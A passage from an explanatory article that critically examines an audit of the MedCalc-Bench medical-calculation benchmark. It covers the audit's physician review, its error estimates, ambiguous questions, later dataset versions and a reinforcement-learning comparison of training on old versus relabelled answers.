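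The physicians' answers matched the old label in 10 of the 50 flagged cases, which shows that Gemini also flagged some correct labels. If that rate held for all 286 flagged cases, about 229 of their old labels would be wrong. That is 22 percent of the test set, not counting any errors among the other 761 cases. The paper's "at least 27%" is therefore not a firm minimum. But the physicians' count may overstate the accuracy of both sets of labels, because a whole-number score below 20 could be one point off and still match, while the benchmark requires such scores to be exact.

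Nobody can tell how often a second physician would have agreed with the first. In at least three cases, neither label matched the physician's answer, and some of those answers may be mistaken or reflect only one of several reasonable readings. The physicians could look up formulas on MDCalc, the site Gemini had been told to prefer, so the physicians and Gemini may have agreed partly because they used the same source.

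### From 50 cases to the whole test set

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues estimate the average relative error across all 1,047 questions. They assume the 50 reviewed cases are typical of the 286 flagged ones. For the other 761, they assume every old label is perfect, which favours the old labels, and every new label is as far from the old one as the 5 percent limit allows.

That limit is a share of the larger value, while the relative error uses the average of the two. If the larger value is 100 and the smaller is 95, the relative error is 5/97.5, or 5.13 percent. The estimates are then:

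- Old labels: (286/1,047) × 72.7% + (761/1,047) × 0% ≈ 20%
- New labels: (286/1,047) × 20.1% + (761/1,047) × 5.13% ≈ 9%

The 20 percent is the average size of the error, not the share of labels that are wrong. A few very large errors could produce the same average as many small ones. The confidence interval for the old labels, 13.1 to 27.1 percent, slightly overlaps the interval for the new ones, 5.9 to 13.5 percent.

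The calculation is less cautious than the paper suggests. The 5 percent limit holds for only 601 of the 761 questions, because the other 160 have no new label to compare. The 50 reviewed cases also came from a list ranked by disagreement, so their old labels are probably worse than those of the flagged group as a whole. However, one simplification makes the calculation more cautious, because questions the physicians judged unanswerable add nothing to the average, even though the old labels gave a number for them.

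### Questions with more than one right answer

Some disputes had no single right answer. The physicians commented on at least eight questions that don't specify which moment the score should describe, even though the notes follow a patient over weeks or months. A severity score can be low on arrival, high two days later and low again at discharge. Mr Hart's two furosemide doses pose the same problem. Khandekar and colleagues had asked for values from the first day of admission, but they acknowledge that this day is sometimes hard to identify.

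Other answers depend on which version of a rule applies. Doctors convert opioid doses into an equivalent amount of morphine to compare their strength. Older US guidance multiplied high doses of methadone by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A daily dose of 100 mg of methadone is equivalent to 1,200 mg of morphine under the older rule and 470 mg under the current one. Some US states still publish the older rule. Gemini's instructions were to use current guidelines, so a label based on the older rule could count as a likely error even if it was right when the patient was treated.

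Stating the date and the formula in the question would settle most of these cases. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added the calculator's formula to each question in a later version of the dataset. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. Much of that gain probably came from the model no longer having to recall the formula, but the change also specified which version of the formula the benchmark used.

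### Later versions and other checks

The benchmark's authors began replacing the original data in November 2025, shortly before the audit appeared. They released versions 1.1 and 1.2 that month and MedCalc-Bench-Verified in December. In their release notes, they mention repaired calculators and replaced patient notes but do not explain in detail how they chose or checked the new labels. They do not seem to have published a direct reply to the audit.

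The new versions do more than correct the original. According to Ye and colleagues, version 1.2 replaced about 70 percent of the test questions and annotations. It has 1,100 test questions instead of 1,047. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, also uses a set of 1,100 questions, 20 per calculator, under the original name and year. On the *MedCalc-Bench* page where the data first appeared, NCBI promises to archive older versions, but this only helps if researchers report which version they used.

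Scores depend heavily on the version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6 percent on the original and 80.5 percent on version 1.2 when Ye and colleagues ran both. The difference may come partly from better labels and partly from easier questions. A cleaner comparison keeps the questions and the models' answers the same and changes only the labels. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent against the old labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Even this gain may be slightly inflated, because other companies' models may share some of Gemini's mistakes.

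Two other teams also found faults. After a clinician review, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, recommended removing 10.3 percent of the original test questions but otherwise accepted the labels. When they graded the choice of formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent, so many of its correct final answers had rested on a faulty step. A label's final score can likewise be correct even if the values extracted to calculate it are wrong.

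Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed the calculator scripts and reported more than 20 errors. A misspelled word in one script gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. Another script multiplied the strength of fentanyl patches by 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour equivalent to about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60. At least one of the reported errors is not a clear mistake, because the fix replaces a liver score with its newer version.

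To find remaining errors in the Verified test, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed even with the formula. GPT-5.2 solved 140, and the review attributed 19 of the other 58 failures to wrong labels or scoring. Those 19 are 1.7 percent of the 1,100 questions, but this method cannot find a wrong label that either model's answer matched.

### Training on the old and the new labels

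To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. One was rewarded for matching the old labels and the other for matching Gemini's new ones. For each question, each copy wrote eight answers. A readable answer earned 0.1 points, and a correct one earned another 0.9.

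Suppose five of the eight answers to the question about the woman with low blood sugar are 139.392 and three are "unknown". Each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average:

| Label used for the reward | Weight of each "139.392" | Weight of each "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Old (139.392) | +0.34 | −0.56 |
| New ("unknown") | −0.34 | +0.56 |

The old label trains the model to apply the formula where it makes no sense. The anion gap of −2.75 is a worse label but probably does less harm, because a model would have to mistake haemoglobin for albumin to produce it. If none of the eight answers matches the label, all readable answers get the same weight of zero. The most harmful errors are systematic ones that a model can copy, such as those from a script that ignores liver disease. This may be why the gap between the two trained models was much smaller than the 27 percent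 of test labels in conflict.

The table shows how the two copies did on five tests. Where it gives a range, the researchers used two settings for generating answers.

| Test | Source of the test labels | Trained on new labels | Trained on old labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 887 original test questions | Mostly Gemini | 71.4% | 62.6% | 8.7 |
| 50 disputed questions | Physicians | 51.9% | 38.4% | 13.5 |
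| Version 1.2 | Benchmark's authors | 63.1–64.1% | 62.9–63.0% | 0.2–1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | Benchmark's authors | 63.0–64.2% | 61.6–62.3% | 1.4–1.9 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 78.4–79.2% | 78.2% | 0.2–1.0 |

The comparison behind the 8.7-point gap favours the copy trained on the new labels, because Gemini supplied both its training labels and most of the test labels. If Gemini consistently misapplied a rule, that copy would learn the mistake and be marked correct for repeating it. The copy also has an advantage on the 66 of 887 test questions whose correct answer is "unknown", because training on the old labels never rewarded that answer. A copy that never answered "unknown" would lose 7.4 points on those questions, so they could account for much of the gap.

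The physicians' labels make a fairer test, and the copy trained on the new labels still scored clearly higher, by about seven of the 50 questions. Both copies had started at 28 percent. The gap should be smaller on ordinary questions, because these 50 were among those where the old and new labels differed most. The paper's confidence interval for the gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to include the uncertainty from having only 50 questions. It seems to reflect only how much the scores varied between versions of the model saved late in training.

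On the benchmark's later versions, the gap almost disappears. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to differences between these tests and the training task. That explanation is convincing for MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but less so for versions 1.2 and Verified, which ask for the same kind of calculation as the training set. More likely, much of the 8.7-point gap came from abstention and from Gemini's way of applying the rules. The later versions may also understate the benefit, because any scripts that kept their old errors would favor the copy that had learned them.

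Training on the new labels gave better results in every comparison, and also with all nine combinations of training settings tested on the 887 questions. The new labels therefore fairly clearly help this model, but the gain could be anywhere from about one point to more than ten, depending on whose labels are used for testing. Narrowing that range would require several physicians to label a random sample of the test questions, including ones where the old and new labels agree.
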